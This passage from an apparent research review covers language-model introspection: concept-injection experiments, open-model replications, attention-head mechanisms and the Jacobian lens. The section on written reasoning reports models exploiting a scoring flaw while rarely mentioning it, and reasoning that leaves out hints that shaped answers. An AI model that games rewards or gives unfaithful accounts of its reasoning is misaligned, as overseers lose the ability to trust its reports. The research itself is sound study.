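2. In a new conversation, he explained that he might inject a "thought" into the model's activations. He asked whether it detected one and, if so, what the thought was about.
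3. On injection trials, he added the vector, at a chosen strength, to the residual stream at the same layer, from just before the question to the end of the answer.
4. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged the answers. An answer was a success only if it was coherent, said that there was an injected thought, named the right concept, and reported the thought before it mentioned the concept.

The order in the last step matters because a model can read its own output, and reports that could have come from doing so did not count. For example, after one injection in a late layer, Opus 4.1 began to deny detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" mid-sentence, remarked that this was odd and then reported a thought about amphitheaters.

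Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding on about 20% of trials when Lindsey used the best injection strength and the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the network. None of the nine models reported a thought in 100 trials without an injection. A model with an actual false-alarm rate of 3% could still have no false alarms in 100 trials, but lucky guesses can't explain the successes, since the model also had to name the concept.

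A "yes" from such a model is therefore much more informative than a "no". Suppose a model detects 20% of injections and never raises a false alarm. If 100 of 200 trials contain an injection, it will say "yes" 20 times and be right every time, but 80 of its 180 "no" answers will be wrong.

Models usually did not report weak injections. Strong injections could make the answer about the injected concept itself. For example, a model injected with a "vegetables" vector replied that "fruits and vegetables are good for me". Sometimes a model denied the injection while showing its effects. One model injected with "ocean" said that it detected nothing and that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal".

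Even successful answers contained claims that nobody could check. After an injection of "constellations", Opus 4.1 said that Orion and the Big Dipper had appeared "vividly" in its processing. The experiment confirms that the model identified "constellations" correctly, but not that anything appeared vividly. The model may have confabulated that detail.

The explanation in the prompt also seems to matter a good deal. When Lindsey left it out and asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injections raised the share of affirmative answers from 20% to 42%. But only 2 of 50 answers described anything like the injected concept.

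### Planted words and words held in mind

A model might report an injected concept because the injection makes it misread the text as containing that concept. To test this, Lindsey injected a concept while the model read an unrelated sentence. In one conversation he asked the model what word it was thinking about, and in another he asked it to copy the sentence. All the models did both tasks correctly more often than chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. So the injected concept did not simply replace the text. However, the result depended on the wording of the prompt, and Opus did much worse without the instruction to answer immediately.

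In another test, which did not mention injection, Lindsey asked a model which word came to mind when it read a sentence, but wrote the model's answer himself, for example "bread". He then asked whether the model had meant to say that. Models usually said it was an accident. But if he had added the vector for "bread" to the activations at the sentence, Opus 4.1 was more likely to accept the word as its own, and sometimes made up a reason for it. Injecting an unrelated concept, or injecting "bread" after the planted answer, did not have this effect.

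The model's judgment therefore depended on activations at earlier positions, which a reader of the transcript would not have. Lindsey suggests that the model compares the planted word with what it had been about to say. But it may not need a record of its intention. The altered activations could make the sentence seem related to bread, and the model could then judge "bread" a sensible answer. In this test, injections worked best slightly over halfway through the network and had no effect at the layer that was best for reporting thoughts, so the two abilities probably use different mechanisms.

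Finally, Lindsey tested whether models could hold a concept in mind. He told them to write a given sentence while thinking about aquariums, or while not thinking about them, and measured how closely their activations matched the vector for "aquariums". The match was closer when he told them to think about aquariums, but it was usually above the baseline even when he told them not to. Promising a reward for thinking about aquariums had much the same effect as an instruction to do so.

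In Opus 4.1, the match had disappeared by the last layer, but some of it remained in the Claude 3 models. Opus 4.1 could apparently represent the word without becoming more likely to write it. Lindsey acknowledges that this may not require introspection. A model that can follow an instruction to write about aquariums already has some way of giving the topic more weight, and the same mechanism could work here.

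### Replications in open models

Researchers outside Anthropic can't add vectors to Claude's activations, so they have repeated the experiment on open models, whose weights anyone can download. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They wrote the first part of a conversation themselves, including the model's reply, and added a concept's vector only while the model processed that part. They removed the vector before asking about an injection, so the model could detect it only from the keys and values stored at earlier positions. They measured the probability of "yes" as the next token instead of collecting written answers.

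When the prompt described the injection but gave no further background, the probability of "yes" was 0.3% with an injection and 0.2% without one. The researchers then added the abstract of Lindsey's paper and a document explaining how a transformer passes information between positions. The probability rose to 39.9% with an injection but only to 0.8% without one.

The document made the model's answer depend more on whether there was an injection. The injection multiplied the odds of "yes" by about 1.5 without the document and by about 80 with it. If the document had only made the model more likely to say "yes" in general, it should have raised the odds by a similar factor with and without an injection.

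However, it isn't clear that the model used the explanation. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tried 24 prompts, and the model's accuracy ranged from 50% (chance) to 84%. The best prompt asked vaguely whether some concept seemed especially prominent, and it came with a document of meaningless filler. On Llama 3.3 70B, the explanatory document instead lowered accuracy from 75% to 38%.

Some of the information about the injection never reached the output. The researchers used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the residual stream at earlier layers, to see which token the model would have favoured if processing had stopped there. After an injection, the probability of "yes" came close to 100% around layers 58 to 62 of 64, but dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. Testing only a model's written answers can therefore underestimate how sensitive it is to an injection.

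Ely Hahami and colleagues studied the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B in *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025). With Lindsey's procedure, the model detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time, as often as Opus. But small changes to the prompt made its performance collapse, and it never correctly named several concepts injected together. It was better at classifying an injection's strength, with up to 70% accuracy. A model could judge strength from how much the injection disturbs its processing, without any information about which concept was injected.

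An attempt to reproduce Lindsey's original experiment on the much larger Llama 3.1 405B tried injections at many layers and strengths, but none of the model's answers met his conditions. Lindsey had suggested that introspection might improve as models become more capable, because the two most capable models he tested, both Opus models, were also the most successful. A success at 8 billion weights and a failure at 405 billion don't fit that pattern. The ability may depend more on post-training, or on the choice of prompt.

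### A push towards "yes", or more random answers

An injection might make a model more likely to say "yes" to any question. It might also spread the model's probability more evenly over the possible answers. Either effect would produce more reports of injected thoughts, because a model usually says "no" when asked whether it detects one.

If $d$ is the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no", and we ignore all other tokens, then

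$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}$$

A push towards "yes" adds to $d$, while a loss of certainty shrinks $d$ towards zero. The table shows how the probability of "yes" changes on three invented questions if an injection adds 2 to $d$ or halves it.

| Question | No injection | Push towards "yes" | Loss of certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly "no" ($d = -4$) | 2% | 12% | 12% |
| Toss-up ($d = 0$) | 50% | 88% | 50% |
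| Clearly "yes" ($d = 4$) | 98% | 99.8% | 88% |

Lindsey repeated the injections with unrelated questions to which Opus 4.1 normally answered "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. This counts against both explanations, provided that the model didn't favor "no" more strongly on those questions than on the question about thoughts. If it favored "no" much more strongly, the same push toward "yes" could have been too weak to change its answers.

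Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also included toss-up questions, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. On these, the probability of "yes" changed by at most 8 percentage points. If an injection multiplied the odds of "yes" by 80 on every question, a probability of 50% would rise to about 99%, so a general push toward "yes" can't explain their main result.

The evidence on lost certainty is less clear. Answers to obvious questions hardly moved, but answers to questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, moved by up to 26 points. Under several prompts, these answers moved more than the answer to the question about injection. Still, a loss of certainty can't raise a probability from below one half to above it. To reach 84% accuracy with the best prompt, the model must have said "yes" to at least 68% of injections, so lost certainty can't be the whole explanation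 for that result.

The results differ in other models. *Introspection or entropy?*, a LessWrong post, compared how several open models answered the question about injected thoughts with how they answered unrelated factual questions. It concluded that their reports did not meet the requirements for introspection, and that much of the effect could come from a change in entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads probability across possible outputs. According to *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Hahami and colleagues also found that a general shift towards answering "yes" explained part of Llama's success on yes-or-no questions. But Llama still showed some ability on a harder task with ten sentences, where answering "yes" would not help.

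### Detecting something without knowing what

According to Singh and colleagues, Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald argue that models' detection of injections is "content-agnostic". This means that a model registers that something has happened but not which concept is involved. Similarly, a person may hear a noise in the next room without being able to say what made it.

Models sometimes name the right concept, but adding the vector for "bread" makes a model more likely to talk about bread anyway. Once the model has said that it detects a thought, this tendency can produce the right word. If naming works this way, wrong guesses should be words the model often produces in general, not words related to the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald found this in large open models, whose most common wrong guess was "apple". Lindsey had noticed something similar in a version of Opus 4 that Anthropic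 had trained to avoid refusals. When that version reported a thought without any injection, it most often named "apple" and "elephant".

Opus 4.1 also reported injected thoughts when the vectors had no known meaning. Lindsey injected random vectors much larger than the usual injections, and the model reported a thought in 9 of 100 trials. When he injected concept vectors with their signs reversed, the model detected them about as well as ordinary ones, but the words it named, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", had no apparent pattern. It probably detected the change but misidentified its content.

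This account also helps explain the failure on Llama 3.1 405B. Lindsey's test requires the model to name the injected concept correctly, so a model that could detect a disturbance but not identify it would usually fail. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues report that Lederman and Mahowald found injections made "yes" more likely in this model's middle layers, before later layers suppressed that answer.

Some models retain information about the injected concept. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave Qwen a numbered list of nine concepts and asked it for the number of the one they had injected. They shuffled the list, so a tendency to say "death" would not be enough to produce the right number. When they read the answers at a late layer, the model chose correctly 89% of the time for death and 99.9% for programming, but never for cats or bread. Overall, its choices carried 1.66 bits of information about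 the injected concept, out of a possible $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$.

However, the concept could still be active at earlier positions and make the model more likely to choose "death" from the list, without the model representing death as something injected. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this objection. They also found that with the prompt that worked best for naming concepts, the model detected injections no better than chance. So a model can carry information about an injected concept without reporting an injection. It can also report an injection but name the wrong concept.

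### Making the prompt do the work

Injecting a concept also puts the model in an unusual state. In Lindsey's experiment, the injection and the unusual state always occurred together, so a model that detected only that something was odd would have answered as well as one that detected an intervention. Singh and colleagues separated the two by adding a condition they call "gaslight", in which they used prompts to make the model focus on a concept without editing its activations.

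| Trial | Did researchers alter the activations? | Is the state unusual? |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | No | No |
| Injection | Yes | Yes |
| Prompt only | No | Yes |

A model that can detect interventions should report one only on injection trials, while a model that can detect only that something is odd should also report one on prompt-only trials. Four open models often reported injections on prompt-only trials, even when the researchers had explicitly told them to distinguish the two.

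The four models' reports of an injection are therefore unreliable whenever a prompt has an unusual effect. A result from Qwen supports this. In some trials, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected a concept but told Qwen that they had changed its weights by further training. Qwen reported the change about as accurately as when they described the injection correctly, which suggests that it couldn't tell what kind of change they had made.

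But a model could have some access to its own state and still fail the three-way test. A woman who feels dizzy may not know whether a drug or the heat is the cause. If she blames a drug when the cause is the heat, she could still be right that she feels dizzy. Similarly, a model could be wrong about an injection but right that its processing is unusual.

Even this weaker report would need a further test, because a model may detect that something is odd from the text alone. Language models constantly estimate how likely each word is, and a strange prompt is unlikely text. An injected concept may affect the same mechanism without any change to the words. Lindsey had suggested that models might detect a mismatch between their activations and the context, and that such a mechanism may respond only to certain kinds of unusual activity, since the model detected some concepts better than others.

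*A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, published in September 2026, disputes the contrast that this test relies on. It argues that detecting an anomaly can be a form of introspection under Lindsey's criteria if the report depends on the internal change through an internal route and does not merely put the change into words. Singh and colleagues also require second-order computation, and they say that even success on the three-way test would not establish that such computation occurred.

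### From a change to a report

Uzay Macar and colleagues, including Lindsey, studied how an injection leads to a report in Google's Gemma 3 27B. As Pearson-Vogel and colleagues describe the results, some features in later layers produce "no" by default, and an injection causes features in earlier layers to suppress them, so the model can answer "yes". Claude 3.5 Haiku has a similar mechanism for questions about people. It declines to answer by default, but its features for familiar names suppress that default.

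Macar and colleagues then removed the directions associated with refusal from Gemma's activations. Its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. If the model had merely become more likely to say "yes", false alarms should have risen much more. So Gemma seems to have had information about many of the injections it denied detecting, and the mechanism that makes it refuse requests seems to have also stopped it from reporting them.

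Post-training seems to help models detect injections but make them less willing to report them. Macar and colleagues found no ability to detect injections in base models, and the base models Lindsey tested reported thoughts about as readily without an injection as with one. Post-training also teaches assistants to decline certain requests and may teach them to deny having thoughts. Some older Claude models were reluctant to take part in the experiment. Some versions trained to avoid refusals did better, but others raised many false alarms.

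The base models' failure doesn't prove that post-training creates the ability from nothing. A base model continues text, so it may answer as any of many characters would, and asking it "do you detect a thought?" may not reveal whatever information it has.

Models can also learn to detect steering through training. In work cited by *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Joshua Fonseca Rivera and David Africa trained models to do this and found that a model may detect steering and still be influenced by it. Singh and colleagues left such models out of their experiments because training may create a mechanism for that one task, which would tell us little about whether models can introspect in general.

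The September 2026 study traced the path from injection to report through individual attention heads. It gave three small models a prompt with ten labelled tokens and injected a concept at one of them, or at none. Each model had to give the label of the altered token or answer "none". The study used only the scores for the first token of the answer, so it needed no other model as a judge, and the tested model had no earlier output to read.

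| Model | Right label after an injection | "None" without an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

Guessing among the ten labels would be right 10% of the time. Accuracy was below that with random vectors of the same size, so they did not have the same effect as concepts. The models also gave few correct labels when the researchers put the concept's name into the text instead of injecting it. This is some evidence that the models were not just pointing to odd words, though a single word is a much weaker influence than a prompt that makes a model dwell on a concept. The accuracies are somewhat inflated because the researchers kept the 300 concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials.

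These figures are averages over six kinds of label, and the results for some kinds differ greatly. When the labels were digits in shuffled order, Llama could often locate a change but was very bad at detecting whether there had been one. It found the right position after 36% of injections but correctly answered "none" on only 13% of trials without an injection.

The study found different heads for these two parts of the task. "Gate" heads in the middle layers affect whether a model reports any position. The researchers selected 32 of them in each model, about 3% to 4% of all its attention heads. When they took a run with an injection and replaced these heads' outputs with those from a run without one, the models answered "none" more often. The opposite replacement made models report positions when there was no injection.

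One or two "router" heads in a later layer affect which position the model names. After an injection, these heads attend more to the token just after the altered one. When the researchers made the heads attend to the token after a different candidate position, the model named that position most often.

They then combined the gate heads' outputs from an injection at one position, such as the third token, with the router heads' outputs from an injection at another, such as the seventh. The models answered with the router heads' injection position on 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' injection position on 3% to 5%. But the router heads' outputs could not fully restore position reports when the gate heads' outputs came from a run without an injection. So a model can contain information about where a change occurred and still answer "none".

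The gate heads may also explain why models detect some concepts better than others. The concepts that models located accurately changed the activations in directions that better matched the gate heads' queries, though the changes were not much larger than those from other concepts. In Qwen, for example, the main change in the keys was 1.22 times as large for the well-located concepts, but the queries picked it up 1.80 times as strongly. A missed injection may therefore be large enough to detect but in a direction that these heads hardly respond to.

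This is good evidence that internal changes affect the reports through an internal route. It doesn't show that the gate heads monitor the model's states as such. Attention heads normally read what other components have written into the residual stream, and the gate heads may be doing the same when a concept appears that the text gives no reason for. Ordinary training doesn't include injected vectors, so the heads presumably have some other use. If researchers found that use, they could test whether the heads respond to unusual states in general or only to particular kinds of content.

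### The evidence in December 2026

The replications used different models, prompts and scoring methods, so their results are hard to compare. Singh and colleagues could not reproduce the effect in Qwen2.5-72B. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also found little effect when they used a similar prompt and no background document, with accuracy at 55%. Adding any of their five documents raised accuracy to between 79% and 94%. A model's failure to detect injections under one prompt is therefore poor evidence that it can't detect them under another.

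Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, tried to resolve this by running the existing experiments on a wide range of models. He also examined whether models deny injections because they have learned to deny that an AI has mental states, and how far the results could be explained without introspection. He calls the findings "fairly messy". He concludes that other factors can account for much of what looks like introspection and generally weaken the case for it, though he doesn't think the question is settled.

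His conclusion depends partly on where the burden of proof lies. He argues that we shouldn't assume introspection is a likely result of current training, so if simpler processes explain most of the reports, the rest are weak evidence for it. Someone who thought introspection helps a model predict text or act as an assistant might give the remaining successes more weight, but would still need to explain why the successes depend so much on the prompt.

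Lindsey's strongest results on introspection came from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, but nobody outside Anthropic can run the three-way test on those models' activations. Even if open models confuse a prompt with an injection, Opus might not. Shiller therefore thinks it is up to researchers with special access to show that their models differ from the open ones.

Anthropic could run the three-way test on Opus 4.1 and its current models, using the prompts that worked best elsewhere. It could also compare versions of one model saved at different stages of post-training, to see when detection appears and whether denials appear with it. Outsiders can do this only for the few models whose developers release such versions. If Opus reported injections but not equally unusual prompts, researchers could look for the components responsible for the difference and check whether removing them stops the reports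 without affecting anything else.

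## Which of its internal processes can a language model describe?

Researchers choose the concepts they inject, but most people who ask a model about itself want to know how it reached an ordinary answer. Researchers can check the model's explanation only if they have another way to find out how it reached the answer, as they do for simple addition.

### Adding 36 and 59

Language models learn their own strategies for solving problems during training. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) points out that even the developers do not know these strategies at first. Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. It uses two routes at once. One works with rough values, such as "about 36" and "about 60", and estimates that the answer is near 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. The answer is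 therefore 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

The estimate can be rough, because anything between 90 and 100 leads to 95. An estimate of 88 would lead to 85, so we would expect wrong answers from this route to be off by ten.

When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the one, and then adding the tens. Neither route carries a one, so the explanation is a confabulation, like those of the shoppers who praised the quality of identical stockings.

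The mismatch probably comes from training. The model learned to explain addition by training on text in which people explain it, but it learned to add because correct answers improved its predictions. Nothing in training required the explanation to match the method. A pupil could still learn addition from the explanation, even though it misdescribes how the model adds.

### Does written reasoning mention what changed the answer?

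The reasoning a model writes before it answers can affect the answer, because the model takes that reasoning as input when it produces each later token. But the written reasoning may leave out other things that affected the answer.

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues tested whether GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, when explaining their answers, mentioned what had influenced them. In one test, the right option in every worked example in the prompt was (A). The models then chose (A) more often, even when it was wrong. In another test, the prompt suggested a wrong answer, and GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by about 36 percentage points. Of 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, only one mentioned the bias.

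Yanda Chen and colleagues ran a similar test in 2025 on models trained to reason before answering. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. In another experiment, models learned during training to exploit a flaw in the scoring. They exploited it on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of six environments they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

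Tests without hints have found much lower rates of misleading reasoning. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues asked models pairs of questions, such as whether one thing is bigger than another and then the same question with the two things swapped. A model that says "yes" to both has contradicted itself, and its reasoning for at least one answer was probably made up to fit that answer. GPT-4o-mini did this on 13% of pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which left most hints out of its reasoning in the other tests, did so on only 0.04% when it reasoned before answering.

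A model's written reasoning is also more likely to show that it used a hint when the hint is hard to use. In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave models hints that took several steps to work out, and the models' reasoning almost always showed that they had used them. A hint that simply gives the answer can affect a model's response without any written steps.

When a model's explanation leaves out a hint that influenced its answer, we can't tell from the text whether the model could have mentioned the hint or had no access to the hint's influence. To distinguish these cases, researchers need to know which of its own activations a model can describe.

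### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a way to look for such activations. They worked at Anthropic and mostly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each layer $\ell$ they computed

$$J_\ell = \underset{t' \geq t}{\text{average}} \;\; \frac{\partial h_L(t')}{\partial h_\ell(t)}$$

The fraction measures how much a very small change to the vector at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ would change the final vector at position $t'$, which can be the same as $t$ or later. The average covers many positions in 1,000 prompts. The result is a table of numbers, called an averaged Jacobian, that converts an activation into its typical effect on the model's current or later output.

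To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by this table and apply the model's usual output step:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U \, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

This gives a ranked list of tokens. The logit lens, which Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used on Qwen, is the same calculation without $J_\ell$. It works less well in earlier layers, where the model represents information differently than it does in the final layers.

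The lens averages a direction's effect across contexts. Suppose changing an activation in one direction raises the score of "spider" by 3 points in half of all contexts and lowers it by 3 in the other half. The average effect is zero, so the lens ignores that direction. If another direction raises the score by 1 point in nearly every context, the lens associates it with "spider". The lens therefore finds directions that generally make a word available, even if the model is not about to say it.

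At any moment, only about 25 of these directions are strongly active in the middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues use "J-space" to mean what a small combination of these directions can represent. J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the activations. Hugging Face's *J-Space* (2026) explains that this figure doesn't measure its share of the network or of the network's information. Many of the 25 words also belong to the same idea. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the listed words were present at each comma, and only one or two in any one layer.

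### The same activity in reports and silent reasoning

In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. When they replaced the direction for soccer with the one for rugby, Claude named rugby.

This result follows partly from the method, which selects directions for their effect on words. The same directions also affect reasoning that the model never writes down, which was less predictable. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude answers "8" without mentioning spiders. "Spider" appears in the lens partway through the network, and replacing it with "ant" changes the answer to "6".

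The researchers also represented concepts by methods that didn't use the lens, then split each representation into its J-space part and the rest. The table shows how often swapping each part put the new concept among the model's five most likely reports, or made the new answer to a two-step question the most likely one.

| What the researchers swapped | Reports that changed | Answers that changed |
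|---|---|---|
| Lens directions for the words | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| The rest of the concept | 5% | 28% |
| The rest, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space part usually contained only 6–7% of the variation in the first experiment and 10–15% in the second, so its effect was large relative to its size. The last row suggests that the rest of the representation worked mostly by changing the J-space later.

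Swapping the "spider" direction might also change the answer only because that direction contains some of the direction for "8". The researchers tested this by swapping the answers directly. Swapping the animal took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer, which is consistent with the model first identifying the animal and then its number of legs.

They also found that training a model to say something in one situation can change how it acts in another. They taught Claude Haiku 4.5 to write reflections on honesty and similar principles when someone interrupted a task to ask for them. In later tests, its average dishonesty score when reporting on fabricated software bugs fell from 0.25 to 0.07, even though nobody asked for reflections. Removing the lens directions for words about ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22.

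### Spanish, French and the length of a line

The clearest evidence that the J-space is involved in some tasks and not others comes from tests on eight passages that never name their own language. With a Spanish passage, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while Claude read the question. Claude then answered "French" when asked for the language. It named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, and gave "Bonjour" instead of "Hola" as the word for "hello".

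But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it still detected an inserted French sentence. The word "Spanish" had appeared in the lens during all four kinds of task, but changing it affected only two. So a word's appearance in the lens is not enough to show that the model is using the concept for the task.

Sometimes the relevant information doesn't appear in the lens until someone asks for it. Claude can continue a text with lines of a fixed width, which requires some record of how long each line is. No numbers appeared in the lens while it did this, and changing counts in the forties to counts in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the same change moved the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the answer changed from F to S.

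Asking a model a question can bring information into a form that the model can report. This complicates introspection, because a model may correctly say that a line has 46 characters even though nothing in its J-space represented that number when it decided where to break the line.

### What was lost when the activity was suppressed

Gurnee and colleagues then removed the ten most active lens directions at every position across a range of layers, except those for words the model was likely to say next. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on fourteen tasks. Even under the strongest suppression, the model did about as well as before at multiple-choice exams, judging whether a text was positive, and finding an answer in a passage. Its accuracy on two-step questions dropped almost to zero. On summaries, translation, analogies and sonnets, it did worse than Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, did without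 suppression.

Performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its working. The model apparently used written intermediate results in place of some of those in the J-space. Written reasoning can therefore contribute much to solving a problem even when it is an incomplete explanation of how the model solved it.

The researchers describe what a model can still do without its J-space as automatic processing, but they can't say in advance which tasks that will include. If "automatic" means only that, then it is true by definition that automatic tasks don't need the J-space. The division also differs from what human experience might suggest. For example, translation got much worse, although continuing a Spanish text didn't depend on the word "Spanish" in the J-space.

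Under milder suppression of the J-space, Claude still described its own processing and experience fluently, but in flatter, more mechanical language. The same thing happened when it described the experience of an imagined person opening a letter, so the J-space seems to support language about experience in general. The effect is not evidence that Claude's descriptions of its own experience are accurate.

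### A partial replication

Anthropic invited comments from outside experts and published them as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). One of the experts, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, also worked with two junior researchers to repeat some of the experiments on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B.

The replication had mixed results. Swapping directions changed the model's reports only weakly, and telling the model to hold something in mind moderately changed the lens's output. The experiments on several languages worked, but those on poetry and arithmetic failed. On two-step questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, so the intermediate swaps may have worked because related concepts, such as France and Paris, have similar directions. Nanda thinks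 that mistakes in the replication or the model's weaker abilities could explain the failures.

He is convinced that models have some kind of working memory for intermediate results and that the lens gives partial access to it. He is less sure about its detailed properties, and expects the lens to miss some concepts and produce false positives. For instance, it can find only concepts that correspond to a single token. Even on Claude, when Gurnee and colleagues swapped countries, animals, months or numbers in simple factual questions, the expected answer ranked first in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 with a swap of double strength. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the lens before the swap.

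### How close is the parallel with people?

Gurnee and colleagues took their hypothesis from global workspace theory. According to this theory, specialised systems in the brain do most of their work separately and unconsciously. Information becomes available for speech and deliberate thought when it enters a workspace that all these systems can access. In their commentary, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, find close parallels in Claude: the J-space holds little at a time, many different tasks can use its contents, and routine work carries on without it.

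They had asked whether information enters the J-space all at once, as it seems to enter the human workspace. In response, Anthropic's researchers gave Claude sentences in which one word was a numerical mixture of two country names. The early layers represented the two countries roughly in proportion to their shares of the mixture. From about a third of the way through the network, the activations settled on one country or the other.

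Dehaene and Naccache also list important differences. Activity in the brain can sustain itself through loops, while a transformer's layers pass information only forward until the model produces the next token. The J-space shares its units with the rest of the model's processing, whereas the theory predicts that certain neurons have a special role in the human workspace. Claude has no body and no lasting memory of past events. Dehaene and Naccache see strong evidence that some information is widely available within the model, but only preliminary signs that the model monitors itself.

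Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study possible consciousness and moral status in AI, are more cautious about the word "workspace". They accept that Claude has a set of representations it can report and reason with, but they aren't yet convinced that these form a single stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects. The lens selects directions for their influence on words, and those directions might have little else in common. Some could be available because they help with arithmetic, and others because they help with stories.

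If one mechanism makes all these representations available, a model that can report which sport it thought of can probably report other contents of its J-space. If there are many mechanisms, researchers would have to test each kind of report separately. Butlin and colleagues call the study the most significant evidence about consciousness so far from research on model internals, but they remain very uncertain whether any model has experiences.

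### Checking a report against the state

The study suggests that a model may be able to report concepts in its J-space but have to guess about the rest, which could explain why some self-reports are accurate and others invented. When Claude Opus 4.5 computed (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers. The model might therefore accurately report that it reached 21 first, but make up an explanation about carrying the 1 when asked how it added 4 and 17.

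Dehaene and Naccache make the same connection with the addition study, although they note that the evidence is still thin. A researcher could test this connection by using the lens on Claude 3.5 Haiku while it adds 36 and 59. If the final 95 was in the J-space but the rough estimate and the last digit were not, that would help explain why the model can report its answer but not its method. If the estimate and the last digit were also there, the model's false explanation would need another cause, such as a habit learned in post-training.

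Researchers can also compare what a model writes with what the lens shows. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues found out which of two outcomes Claude preferred, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food, then wrote the start of its answer so that it chose the other one. The word "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens, far more than in the base model. Yet in 88% of cases Claude went on to argue for the choice it had been given, so its text alone would have given a misleading impression of its preferences.

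The lens can't settle such cases without an intervention. Suppose a researcher replaces "spider" with "ant" inside a model while it works out the number of legs, then asks which animal it used. If the model answers "ant", its report may depend on the altered state. But the researcher has to stop the swap before asking. Otherwise, the model could answer "ant" by working out the animal again. The researcher also has to hide the answer "6", because the model could infer the animal from it.

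Passing this test would show that a report is causally grounded, but not that the model represents its own thinking. Many of the reports in the study aren't about the model. The answer "French", for example, describes a passage. Naming a sport is closer to introspection, but an active concept can make a model say the corresponding word without introspection, as in Lindsey's example of a model made to say "love". Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the J-space may contain ordinary representations in a more accessible form, rather than representations of other internal states.

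Their best candidate for self-monitoring comes from trials in which they told Claude not to think about something while it copied a sentence. The forbidden concept usually appeared in the lens anyway. The word "damn" appeared too, in 82% of trials, compared with 30% for the base model. "Damn" never appeared when they told either model to think about the concept. Claude seems to have registered its failure, but the instruction alone could have produced the word. To find out, researchers would need to compare trials in which the concept appeared with trials in which it didn't.

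The same approach could help explain why models leave hints out of their written reasoning. If a hint appeared in the J-space and removing it from there changed the answer, the model probably had the hint in a form it could have reported. If the hint changed the answer without appearing there, the model may have been unable to report its influence, or the lens may have missed the hint.
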